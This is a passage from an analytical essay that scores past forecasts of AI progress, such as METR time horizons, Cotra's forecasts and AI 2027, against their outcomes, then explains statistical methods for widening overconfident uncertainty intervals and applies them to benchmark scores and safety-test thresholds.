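The survey's respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. Such forecasts are usually measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The median forecasts score 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time,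 but three related questions are too few for this difference to be meaningful. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

The worst numerical miss was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, where the median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. A better figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. On a logarithmic scale, the old starting figure accounts for about half the miss, and unexpectedly fast growth accounts for the rest. A wider range would have covered both errors, but checking the starting figure would have removed the first.

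### METR's trend from March 2025

METR's time horizons allow a fuller test, because METR published a growth rate with an interval and later measured the growth again. The first version of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 212 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of 59 minutes.

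In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The new doubling time is far outside the old interval, with a z_old of −6.0 on a logarithmic scale.

For the level, suppose a reader in March 2025 had started from 59 minutes and extended the trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on 24 February 2025, 634 days before METR's November report. After t days at a doubling time of d, a time horizon h has grown to

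h × 2^(t/d)

With d = 212, this gives 7.8 hours, and the ends of the interval give 5.7 and 12.9 hours. The measured 27 hours is about twice 12.9 hours, and z_old is +4.9.

That z is too large, because the range from 5.7 to 12.9 hours leaves out two sources of error. The starting value of 59 minutes was uncertain by a factor of about 1.7 upwards. Including that raises the upper limit from 12.9 to 16 hours and reduces z to +3.4. If the 27-hour figure is also uncertain by a factor of two either way, as has been typical of METR's measurements, z_both is +2.4. The forecast still misses, but the miss looks much less extraordinary.

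The larger omission is that growth rates change. The interval of 171 to 249 days says how much the estimate of *past* growth might move if METR redrew its tasks, and it would be just as narrow if everyone knew that growth was about to speed up. A forecast interval needs a further term:

u_forecast = √(u_start² + t²(u_rate² + s_rate²))

Here u_start is the standard error of the starting value, in doublings; u_rate is the standard error of the past growth rate, in doublings per day; and s_rate is the typical change in that rate from one period to the next. Resampling tasks and models gives u_start and u_rate but no information about s_rate.

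The paper's data can be used to estimate s_rate, the uncertainty in the growth rate, roughly. Models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 104 days, about half the long-run figure. Extending that trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives 67 hours in November 2026, which is 2.5 times too high. The long-run trend, fitted to the same project's data, gives 7.8 hours, so the result lies between the two forecasts. If s_rate is half the gap between the two growth rates, the 95% forecast interval runs from about 1 hour to about 70. The lower end implies almost no growth, so this interval may be wider than the data warranted, but it shows that the published interval included little of the real uncertainty.

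Later results fell outside the interval, but the error lies with readers who took it for a forecast. Kwa and colleagues wrote that their sensitivity analysis left out most of their uncertainty, which came from future changes in the trend and from differences between test tasks and real work. They added that training models to act over many steps, limits on computing power, and the use of AI in AI research might change the growth rate.

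The paper's explicit forecast, still unresolved, gives an 80% range of late 2028 to early 2031 for reaching a time horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. The time horizon was 27 hours in November 2026, which is 2.6 doublings short of one month. Growth would have to slow to about one doubling every 260 days for the date to fall inside the range. At the current rate, the time horizon would reach one month around September 2027.

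### The January 2026 interval

By January 2026 METR had shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 to 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161. The November figure of 110 days (3.6 months) is just inside that interval, with a z_old of −1.7, but 3.5 months would have been outside it. ErnestScribbler found that treating the human completion times differently changed doubling times by up to 10%. A change of that size could put the November figure anywhere from 99 to 121 days, so it could fall inside or outside the interval.

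The January estimate of 131 days was itself barely inside the previous estimate's interval. METR had previously put the doubling time since 2023 at 165 days, with an interval of 129 to 211, so the change has a z_old of −1.9. Neither update counts as a breach, but both landed near the fast end of the earlier interval. Each estimate reuses much of the data behind the one before, so chance should have moved them less than it moves independent estimates, and the growth rate probably did rise.

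The level test suggests the opposite. Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, had a time horizon of 320 minutes in METR's January table. The next table extends each trend from its starting model to 20 November 2026, when the measured time horizon was 27 hours.

| Starting point | Doubling time | Extrapolated time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 59 minutes | 249 days (slow end) | 5.7 hours |
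| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 59 minutes | 212 days | 7.8 hours |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 59 minutes | 171 days (fast end) | 12.9 hours |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 59 minutes | 104 days (2024 models) | 67 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 320 minutes | 161 days (slow end) | 25 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 320 minutes | 131 days | 36 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 320 minutes | 107 days (fast end) | 55 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 320 minutes | 89 days (models since 2024) | About 90 hours |

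The January trend was too slow judged by its growth rate, but too fast judged by the level it predicted, 36 hours, which is above the measured value. Both judgments can't be right about the same quantity. At one doubling every 110 days, 320 minutes would have grown to 52 hours, nearly twice the measured value.

METR's March correction, which lowered recent models' time horizons, explains some of the gap. The best public model may also have come out some months before the November report, which would have left less time for growth. The rest probably comes from the change in tasks. METR needed harder ones to measure time horizons above 16 hours, and a model can easily have a shorter time horizon on those than on the old set.

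A change in the tasks could also fully explain the March 2025 forecast's miss, but only if the new tasks made time horizons look at least twice as long. A shift that large is possible, since ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could move a time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the comparison with Claude Opus 4.5 suggests that the new tasks make time horizons look shorter, which would mean the March forecast missed by more than it appears to have.

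The acceleration also doesn't look like a quirk of the scale. The easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes could exaggerate growth in 2023 and 2024, when the best models were passing through it, but it can't exaggerate growth from 1 hour to 27 hours.

### A forecast its author gave up too soon

Some forecasters gave a range for the time horizon itself. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. In March, after METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her software forecasts were much too conservative.

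The November value of 27 hours is close to Cotra's median, with a z_old of +0.2. The change of tasks weakens the comparison, and better models may still appear before the year ends. Even so, the forecast looks much better than it did in March. Cotra reported a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the measurement that seemed to refute the forecast, and this interval covers the entire forecast range.

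Forecasts without numbers are harder to score. Cotra had also predicted that AI systems would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. In *Hurtling through 2026*, Cotra writes that in the summer this prediction seemed to have clearly failed, but the case looked more ambiguous on closer inspection.

### Forecasts that ran too fast

People remember the benchmark forecasts that were too low, partly because each one made news. Plenty of forecasts erred the other way.

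In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) looked back at arguments for very rapid progress that had seemed reasonably compelling and that suggested time horizons of about 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The 8-hour figure was one scenario and had no range, so the miss doesn't count as a failure of coverage, but a reader who had planned around 8 hours would have been wrong by a factor of 3.5.

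Early forecasts in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which automated AI research leads to superhuman systems, were also too fast. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the scenario's path required 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%. Another commenter noted that its fastest curve had AI completing 4-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of that year, while GPT-5 had managed only 25-minute tasks at that reliability.

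Whether *AI 2027* is still too fast depends on the measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the scenario's task lengths with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, and finds the scenario more than 100 times too high at 80% reliability. Estimates based on METR's data were 33 and 41 times too high. Some of this gap may depend on who was timed. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the staff who maintained it. If the companies, unlike METR, timed tasks by their own staff, that difference could explain much of the factor of 33, though not the factor of 100.

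Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets another METR study as evidence that the world is several months ahead of the same scenario. In that study, capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Because a scenario contains many predictions, an auditor can conclude that the world is ahead of it or behind it, depending on which prediction they check.

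*2025 in AI predictions* collects public statements about that year, including several that expected faster progress than occurred. One person gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, during 2025, but none did. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then, which the collection marks as mostly false. Forecasts made at 60% should fail 40% of the time, so the Millennium Prize forecast is not evidence of bad calibration without the same person's other forecasts.

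Predictions of a slowdown have not come true so far. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold each year and would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. In November, METR reported a doubling every 110 days, which is the same tenfold yearly rate, but the forecast period has another year left.

### How many independent misses there are

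Among forecasts that gave a range or probability, most of the clear misses predicted progress that was too slow: MATH and MMLU in 2022, MMLU again in 2023, the superforecasters' first round, the olympiad medal and METR's 2025 trend. The main misses that predicted progress that was too fast came from scenarios and single statements without ranges. An auditor could take this as proof that forecasters underestimate AI, and so shift every new forecast towards faster progress.

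These misses have few separate causes. Better language models around 2022 and 2023 account for the first four. The best MATH and MMLU scores of 2023 both depended on GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures sped up around the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. These models are the most likely common cause of the olympiad result and the break in METR's trend. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may be weaker where answers are hard to check, and most benchmarks use answers that are easy to check.

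A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n cases all have a correlation of ρ with one another, they carry as much information about the average error as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Six misses with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.7. With a correlation of 0.2 they are worth 3. So the record contains perhaps two or three independent surprises, and forecasters have since learned of both causes. The 2025 survey, taken just as reasoning models appeared, had medians that leaned only slightly towards slow progress.

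The record of past forecasts is better evidence for how wide intervals should be than for whether to shift them up or down. A forecaster in 2021 had good reason to make their intervals wide enough to include a result like Minerva's, even if they could not have predicted that it would come in the summer of 2022. Forecasters now have similar reason to allow for a slowdown.

### Ranges stated by AI models and by officials

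Analysts increasingly ask language models for estimates, and the models readily give ranges. *FermiEval* (2025) tested such ranges on order-of-magnitude questions with known answers. On average, the models' 99% ranges contained the answer 65% of the time. *CausalDS* (2026) found that newer models' ranges also contain the true value less often than stated.

Under a normal curve, 65% of values lie within 0.93 standard errors of the centre and 99% within 2.58. The models' ranges were therefore about 2.8 times too narrow if their errors were normal, and would need more widening to reach 99% coverage if the errors had a heavy tail. *FermiEval* also tried conformal prediction, which raised coverage to 99% on these questions. Forecasts of AI progress in 2030 are a different kind of question, and nobody has a set of resolved questions of that kind to calibrate against.

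People whose work depends on judging uncertainty are not reliably better at it. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman analysed more than 60,000 judgements by nearly 2,000 national security officials from NATO members and partner countries. When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true a little under 60% of the time. These were probabilities for single statements, so the figure isn't directly comparable with *FermiEval*'s. But both figures come from large sets of questions that the researchers fixed in advance, so they are stronger evidence of overconfidence than any of the AI forecasts above.

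Two minutes of training improved the officials' judgements. Steinhardt also credits practice for setting a higher 95th percentile than the specialists for the MATH score in 2024. Steinhardt chose 97.5%, while the specialists chose 95% despite having almost the same median. Metaculus later gave a 7% chance that the score would end above 97.5%, and more than twice that chance that it would end above 95%.

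### The forecasts and their outcomes

In the table, z means z_old, calculated on a logarithmic scale for times and from the percentile for Steinhardt's forecasts. The 2022 contest and the benchmark part of the 2025 survey are complete sets, while the other rows are hand-picked.

| Case | Forecast | Outcome | Stated range | z | Breach? | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Distribution | – | Yes | One model, released on the deadline |
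| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | About 68% | Distribution of limited width | – | Yes | Better language models |
| Video and altered images, June 2022 | 73.0% and 70.4% | One higher, one lower | Distributions | – | Undecided | – |
| Steinhardt, MATH, June 2023 | Median slightly high | 69.6% | Distribution | −0.2 | No | – |
| Steinhardt, MMLU, June 2023 | Median slightly low | 66th percentile | Distribution | +0.4 | No | – |
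| Hypermind, MMLU, June 2023 | 72.5% in July 2022 | Far above the range | Distribution | – | Yes | Better language models |
| Superforecasters' first round, MATH in 2024 | 95th percentile of 55% | At least 69.6% | Upper limit | – | Yes | Better language models |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% and 8.6% | Happened | Probability only | – | Not scored | Reasoning models |
| Five benchmarks, end of 2025 | Medians | Two close, two higher, one lower | None | – | Not scored | – |
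| METR's doubling time, March 2025 | 212 days | 110 days | 171 to 249 days (95%) | −6.0 | Yes, if read as a forecast | Growth rate and tasks |
| Time horizon extrapolated from March 2025 | 7.8 hours | 27 hours | 5.7 to 12.9 hours | +4.9 | Yes, if read as a forecast | Growth rate and tasks |
| METR's doubling time, January 2026 | 131 days | 110 days | 107 to 161 days (95%) | −1.7 | No | Tasks |
| Cotra's time horizon for the end of 2026 | 24 hours | 27 hours by November | 15 to 40 hours (60%) | +0.2 | Not so far | Tasks |
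| One-month time horizon | Late 2029 | None yet | Late 2028 to early 2031 (80%) | – | Unresolved | – |
| *AI 2027*, SWE-bench Verified, August 2025 | 85% | About 75% | None | – | Not scored; too fast | – |

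## Choosing how much to widen an interval

The table lists six corrections for widening an interval when past intervals of the same kind have been too narrow. The choice between them depends mostly on the available data, because some need several results on one quantity and others need a record of similar estimates with known outcomes. SE is the stated standard error.

| Correction | Formula | Data needed | Main weakness |
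|---|---|---|---|
| Scale factor | SE × √(χ²/(N − 1)) | Several results on one quantity | Treats every result as equally overconfident |
| Added variance | √(SE² + τ²) | Several results on one quantity, or past gaps between similar results | A few results give only a rough τ |
| Errors on errors | A penalty of (1 + 1/(2ε²)) × ln(1 + 2ε²z²) in place of z² | Several results, and a judgement of how uncertain each stated error is | The answer depends on ε |
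| Shlyakhter's rule | Chance of a deviation beyond x ≈ exp(−x/(0.7u + 0.6)) | Past estimates with stated errors and known outcomes | Can only widen, and the record may lack the worst misses |
| Student-t distribution | SE × σ × the t-value for ν, in place of SE × 1.96 | The same, with enough cases to show the tail | A few extreme cases determine ν |
| Past forecast errors | Forecast + percentiles of past errors | Past forecasts and outcomes, but no stated ranges | Future errors may not resemble past ones |

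### Several results on one quantity

Particle physicists often have several measurements of one quantity that disagree by more than their reported errors can explain. The Particle Data Group's *Review of Particle Physics* (2024), the field's standard reference, averages such results and multiplies the error of the average by the Birge ratio, S = √(χ²/(N − 1)), when S is above 1. The group reasons that at least one experiment has probably understated its error and, since nobody knows which, assumes that all of them did so by the same factor. Hanson found that the group had adjusted the error in half of its 64 tables with three or more entries, by a factor of 2.0 on average.

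If two results have equal errors and lie far apart, the scaled error is half the gap between them. For 100 ± 1 and 110 ± 1, the average is 105, S is 7.1 and the scaled error is 5. When χ²/(N − 1) is very large, the Particle Data Group may not publish an average. It would also be right not to average GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 100% and 70.3%, because they came from different harnesses and the average of 85% doesn't describe the model's performance with either one.

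The factor S is unreliable when the number of results, N, is small. *A minimalistic and general weighted averaging method for inconsistent data* (Trassinelli and Maxton, 2024) describes a Bayesian version that multiplies S by a further √((N − 1)/(N − 3)). The extra factor increases S by 6% with 20 results and by 73% with four, and has no finite value with three.

A scale factor also leaves the relative weights of the results unchanged, which is a problem for benchmarks. Suppose a tester runs a model on 50,000 questions in one harness and 500 in another. The first score has a standard error of 0.18 points and the second 1.8, so the first gets a hundred times the weight, although the choice of harness may have shifted both equally. Adding the same variance τ² to each squared standard error corrects this. The auditor raises τ until χ², recalculated with SE² + τ², falls to N − 1. If τ came out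 at 3 points, the standard errors would become 3.0 and 3.5, and the first score would get only about 1.4 times the weight of the second. *Alternative to the application of PDG scale factors* (Erler and Ferro-Hernandez, 2020) proposes a hierarchical model of this general kind.

The physicist Glen Cowan's method, "errors on errors", goes further and gives each stated error an uncertainty of its own. As Canonero and Cowan (2024), in *Uncertain systematics*, explain, ε is the relative uncertainty of a stated systematic error, so ε = 0.5 means that the error bar may itself be off by about half. An ordinary fit charges a result z² for lying z standard errors away. This method charges

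(1 + 1/(2ε²)) × ln(1 + 2ε²z²)

At z = 5 the ordinary penalty, z², is 25, but with ε = 0.5 it is only 7.8, so one outlying result pulls the average less. Using this smaller penalty is equivalent to assuming a Student-t distribution with ν = 1/(2ε²) degrees of freedom. Error bars that are uncertain by 50% (ε = 0.5) give ν = 2, and error bars that are uncertain by 22% give ν = 10.

The method widens an interval only slightly when the results agree and much more when they conflict. *Impact of errors-on-errors on the PDF determination from combined HERA data* (2026) applies it to results from the HERA particle collider, which probed the inside of the proton. In a test of the largest plausible effect, χ² fell from 1,363 to 1,306, with 1,131 expected. The fitted uncertainties widened, but the predictions hardly moved. A scale factor would have widened everything by 10%, including the parts of the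 data that agreed. Somebody has to choose ε by judgement, so Canonero and Cowan suggest varying it over a reasonable range.

### Deriving Shlyakhter's rule

Most AI estimates have no set of rival measurements to compare, so the correction has to come from the record of similar estimates. In Shlyakhter's model, the true standard error is t times the stated one, so for a given t the normalised deviation x follows a normal curve with standard deviation t. The rule averages over the possible values of t:

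p(x) = ∫ f(t) × exp(−x²/(2t²)) / (t√(2π)) dt

f(t) = √(2/π)/u × exp(−(t − 1)²/(2u²)) for t above 1, and zero below

At u = 0, every t is 1 and the curve is normal.

For a large x, most of the integral comes from a narrow range of t. A small t makes such a deviation very unlikely, and a very large t is itself rare. Far above 1, f(t) behaves like exp(−t²/(2u²)), so the product is largest where

t²/(2u²) + x²/(2t²)

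is smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives t² = ux. Each of the two terms then equals x/(2u), so p(x) falls roughly as exp(−x/u). The normal curve has x² in the exponent and this one has only x, which is why its tail is so much longer.

Counting both tails, and for u of at least 1 and x of at least 3, Shlyakhter approximates the chance of a deviation beyond x as exp(−x/(0.7u + 0.6)). Solving for x gives the half-width of a range that misses with probability p:

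x = (0.7u + 0.6) × ln(1/p)

For a 95% range, ln(1/0.05) is 3.0. With u = 1, which fitted physical measurements, x is 3.9 (3.8 from the exact curve), so the usual 1.96 has to grow by a factor of about 2. With u = 3, which fitted population and energy projections, x is 8.1, so the factor is about 4.

The larger factor may still be too small. In *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, Shlyakhter (1994) excluded 144 of the 544 projections in the energy record because they missed by more than 100 stated standard errors, which Shlyakhter argued the forecasters' own model could not have produced. A range of 8 standard errors that contains 95% of the remaining 400 projections contains only about 70% of the original 544.

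### Multipliers from Bailey's data

For each field, Bailey lists the number of combined standard errors needed to contain 95% of the differences. Dividing that number by 1.96 gives the multiplier for the width of a normal 95% interval.

| Field | 95% half-width, in standard errors | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Stable particles | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Medicine | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Particle physics | 3.7 | 1.9 |
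| Nuclear physics | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| National laboratories' key comparisons | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Fundamental constants | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| All interlaboratory work | 9.0 | 4.6 |

These multipliers apply to the difference between two results. For the difference between one result and the true value, the multiplier is about 1.7 in both medicine and particle physics, based on the curves Bailey estimated for single measurements.

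A multiplier for 95% ranges can't be reused at other confidence levels. The next table shows the half-width under each of three heavier-tailed curves, divided by the normal half-width at the same level.

| Level | Student-t, ν = 10 | Student-t, ν = 2 | Shlyakhter's rule, u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 1.2 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
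| 99.9% | 1.4 | 9.6 | 2.5 |

With ν = 2, doubling a 99.9% range would leave it almost five times too narrow, and doubling a 50% range would make it far too wide. The last two columns nearly agree at 95% but differ greatly on either side of it. Shlyakhter's rule widens the middle of the distribution more than the Student-t does because it assumes every stated error is either right or too small, whereas Bailey found that researchers usually judge their ordinary errors well. The Student-t is therefore the better guide for 50% ranges. At 99.9% the two curves differ so much that the choice between them matters more than anything in the original estimate.

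### Ranges from past errors alone

Many forecasts come with no range for the auditor to multiply. Weather, population and economic forecasters often build a range from past errors instead. They subtract each past forecast from its outcome, take percentiles of the differences, and add those to the new forecast.

Epoch AI's survey of forecasts for the end of 2025 illustrates this method and how little AI data there is for it. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the results differed from the median forecasts by −7, +1, +13 and +20 points. If a fifth error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, it has a 60% chance of falling between the lowest and highest of these four. A new median forecast of 50% for a similar benchmark, made about as far ahead, therefore gets a 60% range of 43% to 70%. With n past errors, the range from the lowest to the highest has a level of (n − 1)/(n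 + 1), so a 95% range requires 39 errors. All four errors in the survey also came from the same year of progress, so even 60% overstates how often the range would contain the result.

If the new forecast has its own range, *Factoring out bias and overconfidence* (Siegrist, Ferson and Finkel) recommends combining it with the whole distribution of past errors. A simple way is to draw one value from the forecast's distribution and one past error, add them, and repeat many times. This counts some uncertainty twice if the past errors already contain the noise that the new range describes. Siegrist and colleagues would first remove that noise from the past errors.

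### A procedure for AI results

Shlyakhter's basic procedure is to collect old estimates with known outcomes, calculate x for each, find the u that fits, and widen the new interval to match. It needs a few additions for AI results.

1. Choose the reference set before looking at any later result. It should be a complete set, and its estimates should make the same kind of claim as the new one. Scores on new draws from one pool of questions are a poor guide to scores on a different pool.
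2. Remove the causes that the new interval already includes. If old intervals failed because they ignored groups of related questions, and the new one uses a clustered standard error, recalculate the old intervals with the clustered formula before measuring how often they missed.
3. Widen on the same scale used to calculate x, such as logarithms for time horizons.
4. Publish the original interval next to the widened one, with the factor, the confidence level and the reference set.

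The last step is to report the widening factor with the interval, so that a reader can undo the correction. Shlyakhter advises applying a safety factor only after a standard method has produced the uncertainty, and prefers that experts include it rather than leave it to decision-makers. The Particle Data Group prints its scale factor S beside its averages, so a reader who disagrees with the widening can divide the uncertainty by S.

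### A benchmark score

The model that scored 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of 1.8 points and a 95% interval of 76.5% to 83.5%. The tester might claim that the score would hold on a new draw from the same pool.

The closest complete reference set is the 34 Kaggle competitions scored by accuracy, where the average gap between public and private scores was within about two points in 29. If such gaps follow a normal curve, that share implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. It is probably a little high for this purpose, because the gaps include sampling error from the competitions' own test sets and the 1.8 points already cover sampling. Keeping it as a cautious value for τ gives

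√(1.8² + 1.4²) = 2.3 points

and an interval of 75.5% to 84.5%. The tester would report 76.5% to 83.5% from the sampling of questions, and 75.5% to 84.5% after adding 1.4 points from the Kaggle record. The effective multiplier is about 1.3, but the tester shouldn't carry that number over to other tests. With 50,000 questions the original interval is ±0.35 points. Multiplying by 1.3 gives ±0.46, while adding the variance gives ±2.8. The second is more believable, since errors such as selection on the public score don't shrink just because the test is longer.

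Neither interval covers questions from a new pool. The nearest precedents are the rebuilt ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and two data sets are too few to estimate a variance. It is more honest to say that nobody has measured this uncertainty than to invent a widening factor for it.

### A forecast

Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 60% range of 15 to 40 hours. On a logarithmic scale, the standard error is ln(40/24)/0.84 = 0.61 when calculated from the upper side of the range and 0.56 from the lower side.

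Choosing a reference set is harder here. The 2021 contest on AI benchmarks is the nearest complete set with stated distributions, and two of its four results for June 2022 were clearly in the far tail. Under Shlyakhter's curve, an average of 1.3 out of four results fall outside a 90% range when u is 1, and 2.2 when u is 3. Two misses are consistent with either value of u, so the auditor can show both values.

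| Version | 60% range, in hours | 95% range, in hours |
|---|---|---|
| As stated, with normal tails | 15 to 40 | 8 to 79 |
| Widened with u = 1 | 11 to 57 | 2.9 to 240 |
| Widened with u = 3 | 6 to 105 | 0.3 to 3,100 |

The 60% ranges remain useful even after the heavier correction, but the 95% ranges don't. Their lower ends are impossible in practice, because METR had already measured a time horizon of 5.3 hours by January, and the longest measured horizon can decrease only if METR revises its estimates. With u = 1, the widened curve still puts about 7% of the probability below 5.3 hours. The auditor should cut that part off and scale up the rest so the probabilities add up to 1.

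The measured 27 hours in November lies inside every range in the table, so it gives no reason to prefer one of them.

### When the reference set does not fit

A general factor ignores the details of the estimate being audited. Shlyakhter concedes this and adds that historical data are usually only partly relevant. Widening less because the people who made the estimate have a good reputation is risky, however. Among Bailey's six leading national laboratories, the kind of task predicted the errors far better than the name of the laboratory did. The curves that Bailey fitted to their results give a 95% multiplier of about 1.0 for physical standards such as length and mass, but about 2.9 when the same laboratories measured things like mercury in salmon.

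A high proportion of random error is a better reason to widen an interval less. The Particle Data Group considers its task easier than estimating fundamental constants, because random errors in its data are often at least as large as systematic ones and are easier to estimate. By the same logic, the interval for a score on a 100-question benchmark needs a smaller multiplier than one for a 50,000-question benchmark, because random error makes up more of the total.

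Some reference sets can't be used to choose how much to widen an interval. Shlyakhter looked at 31 studies of leukaemia among workers exposed to electromagnetic fields. The studies' deviations from "no extra risk" resembled the ordinary errors of physics, with u near 1. Shlyakhter thought it premature to conclude that the positive findings were just unrecognised error, because common faults in such studies can also hide a real risk. The proper reference set would be studies of exposures already known to be harmless, and nobody had assembled one.

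When two reference sets are both defensible, publishing the interval under each is better than averaging their widening factors, because readers can compare the two intervals and see how much depends on the choice of reference set.

### Ranges too wide to use

A widened range can reach values that make no sense. Shlyakhter, in *Statistics of Past Errors as a Source of Safety Factors*, applies the rule to the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Climate models of the time gave 1.9°C to 5.2°C. Warming depends on the total strength of feedbacks, f, through

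warming = 1.2°C/(1 − f)

so Shlyakhter widened the range of f, which ran from 0.37 to 0.77, instead of the range of temperatures. Under a normal curve there was a 1% chance of more than 5°C. After widening with u = 1, the warming with the same 1% chance was more than 10°C. But the widened curve also gives some probability to f above 1, where the formula breaks down. Shlyakhter's remedy is to cut off the tail with outside knowledge, and where the limit is itself vague, to let that vagueness show in the final range.

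An interval that is too wide to be useful can still reflect the uncertainty accurately. If the only defensible 95% range for a forecast runs from 5 to 3,000 hours, a planner learns not to rely on any single figure in it. The planner can still use a 60% range, which needs less widening and depends less on the shape of the distribution's tail.

A more serious worry is that people will adjust to the correction. Siegrist and colleagues compare this to traffic lights. Engineers delay the green light because some drivers run the red, but aggressive drivers notice the delay and run the red even later. Similarly, a forecaster who expects an auditor to double every range might narrow it in advance. If a careful forecaster has already allowed for overconfidence, the auditor would be correcting for it a second time. Siegrist and colleagues recommend validation to address this problem. Scoring forecasts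 against outcomes shows whether the ranges are too narrow or too wide, regardless of what forecasters or auditors intended.

### Shifting a biased centre

Widening an interval works poorly when the estimate is off in a known direction. Trassinelli and Maxton simulated measurements of a quantity whose true value was 1, each with a standard error of 0.1, then added one bad result of 1.5 with a stated error a third as large. The ordinary average was 1.166 ± 0.019. Applying a scale factor of 2.9 widened the error to ±0.054 but left the average at 1.166, still three standard errors from the true value. Their method, which treats each stated error as a lower limit, gave 1.018 ± 0.047. On clean data, however, it produced an error bar about twice as wide as necessary.

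Discarding an outlier isn't always safe either. The Particle Data Group warns that the outlier is sometimes right and the main body of results wrong.

For AI scores, a faulty answer key is the clearest case for shifting an interval. Suppose a model scores 76.8% on 500 questions, checkers find 8 wrong keys in a random sample of 200, and the model gets no credit on questions with wrong keys. The estimated share of wrong keys is 4%, so the corrected score is 76.8/0.96 = 80.0%. The 4% has a standard error of 1.4 points, which adds about 1.2 points of uncertainty to the corrected score. Combined with the uncertainty from sampling questions, this gives a standard error of 2.3 points and a 95% interval of 75.5% to 84.5%. Widening the original interval symmetrically to reach 84.5% would also have extended it down to 69%, though there is no evidence for a score that low.

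The average past error can be the wrong amount to shift an estimate by. Siegrist and colleagues describe data on doctors' predictions of how long terminally ill patients would live. The doctors overestimated by a factor of about 5.3 on average, but only 63% of the predictions were overestimates, and about 20% were roughly accurate. Dividing every prediction by 5.3 would make the accurate ones too low and the underestimates worse. Using the full distribution of past errors avoids this, because it sets both how far to move the interval's centre and how much to widen the interval.

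Shifting an interval requires stronger evidence than widening it, because a shift in the wrong direction makes the estimate worse. The cause of the error should be known and still present, as it is with a faulty answer key. The run of AI forecasts that were too low doesn't meet that standard, because it reflects so few independent surprises.

### Whether training makes widening unnecessary

Experience alone does little to make stated uncertainties more reliable. Shlyakhter found that errors in a series of measurements of the neutron's lifetime shrank over the years, but not relative to the stated uncertainties, which shrank too. Of 27 historical ranges for the speed of light that Siegrist and colleagues cite, 13 contain the accepted value, compared with about 19 expected from one-standard-error ranges. Bailey notes that researchers' experience and expertise did not significantly predict whether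 a result held up in the repeats of 100 psychology studies. Among the doctors, the more experienced were generally more accurate, but specialists were less accurate, and so were those who had known the patient longer.

Quick feedback from comparing estimates with known answers has a better record. Weather forecasters get this feedback daily, and two minutes of training improved the probability judgements of officials from NATO countries. The six national laboratories, whose reported uncertainties for physical standards need almost no widening, also check their results against one another, though laboratories that use the same methods can miss the same errors.

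Benchmark testers could get this kind of feedback within days by having a colleague rewrite some of the questions and run them in another harness. People who forecast AI several years ahead can't get feedback that quickly, so the general factors are the best available to them. A tester or forecaster with 40 or more scored intervals should use that record instead, even if it shows that the intervals were too wide.

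## Widening estimates from safety tests

To decide whether a model is safe to release, developers estimate whether a dangerous capability lies below some limit and whether a harmful behaviour is rarer than some rate. The upper end of each estimate's interval matters most for safety, because an underestimate can lead developers to release a dangerous model, which is worse than the unnecessary safeguards an overestimate may lead them to add.

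### Margins below a capability limit

Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that can complete more than 50% of a set of dangerous tasks. A new model completes 40% of just over 200 tasks, with a standard error of 3.3 percentage points, so its score is 3 standard errors below the limit. The table uses the error curve as a probability distribution for the true score, which is reasonable if the developer knows nothing else about the model.

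| Error curve | Chance that the true score is above the limit | Margin that keeps this chance at 1% |
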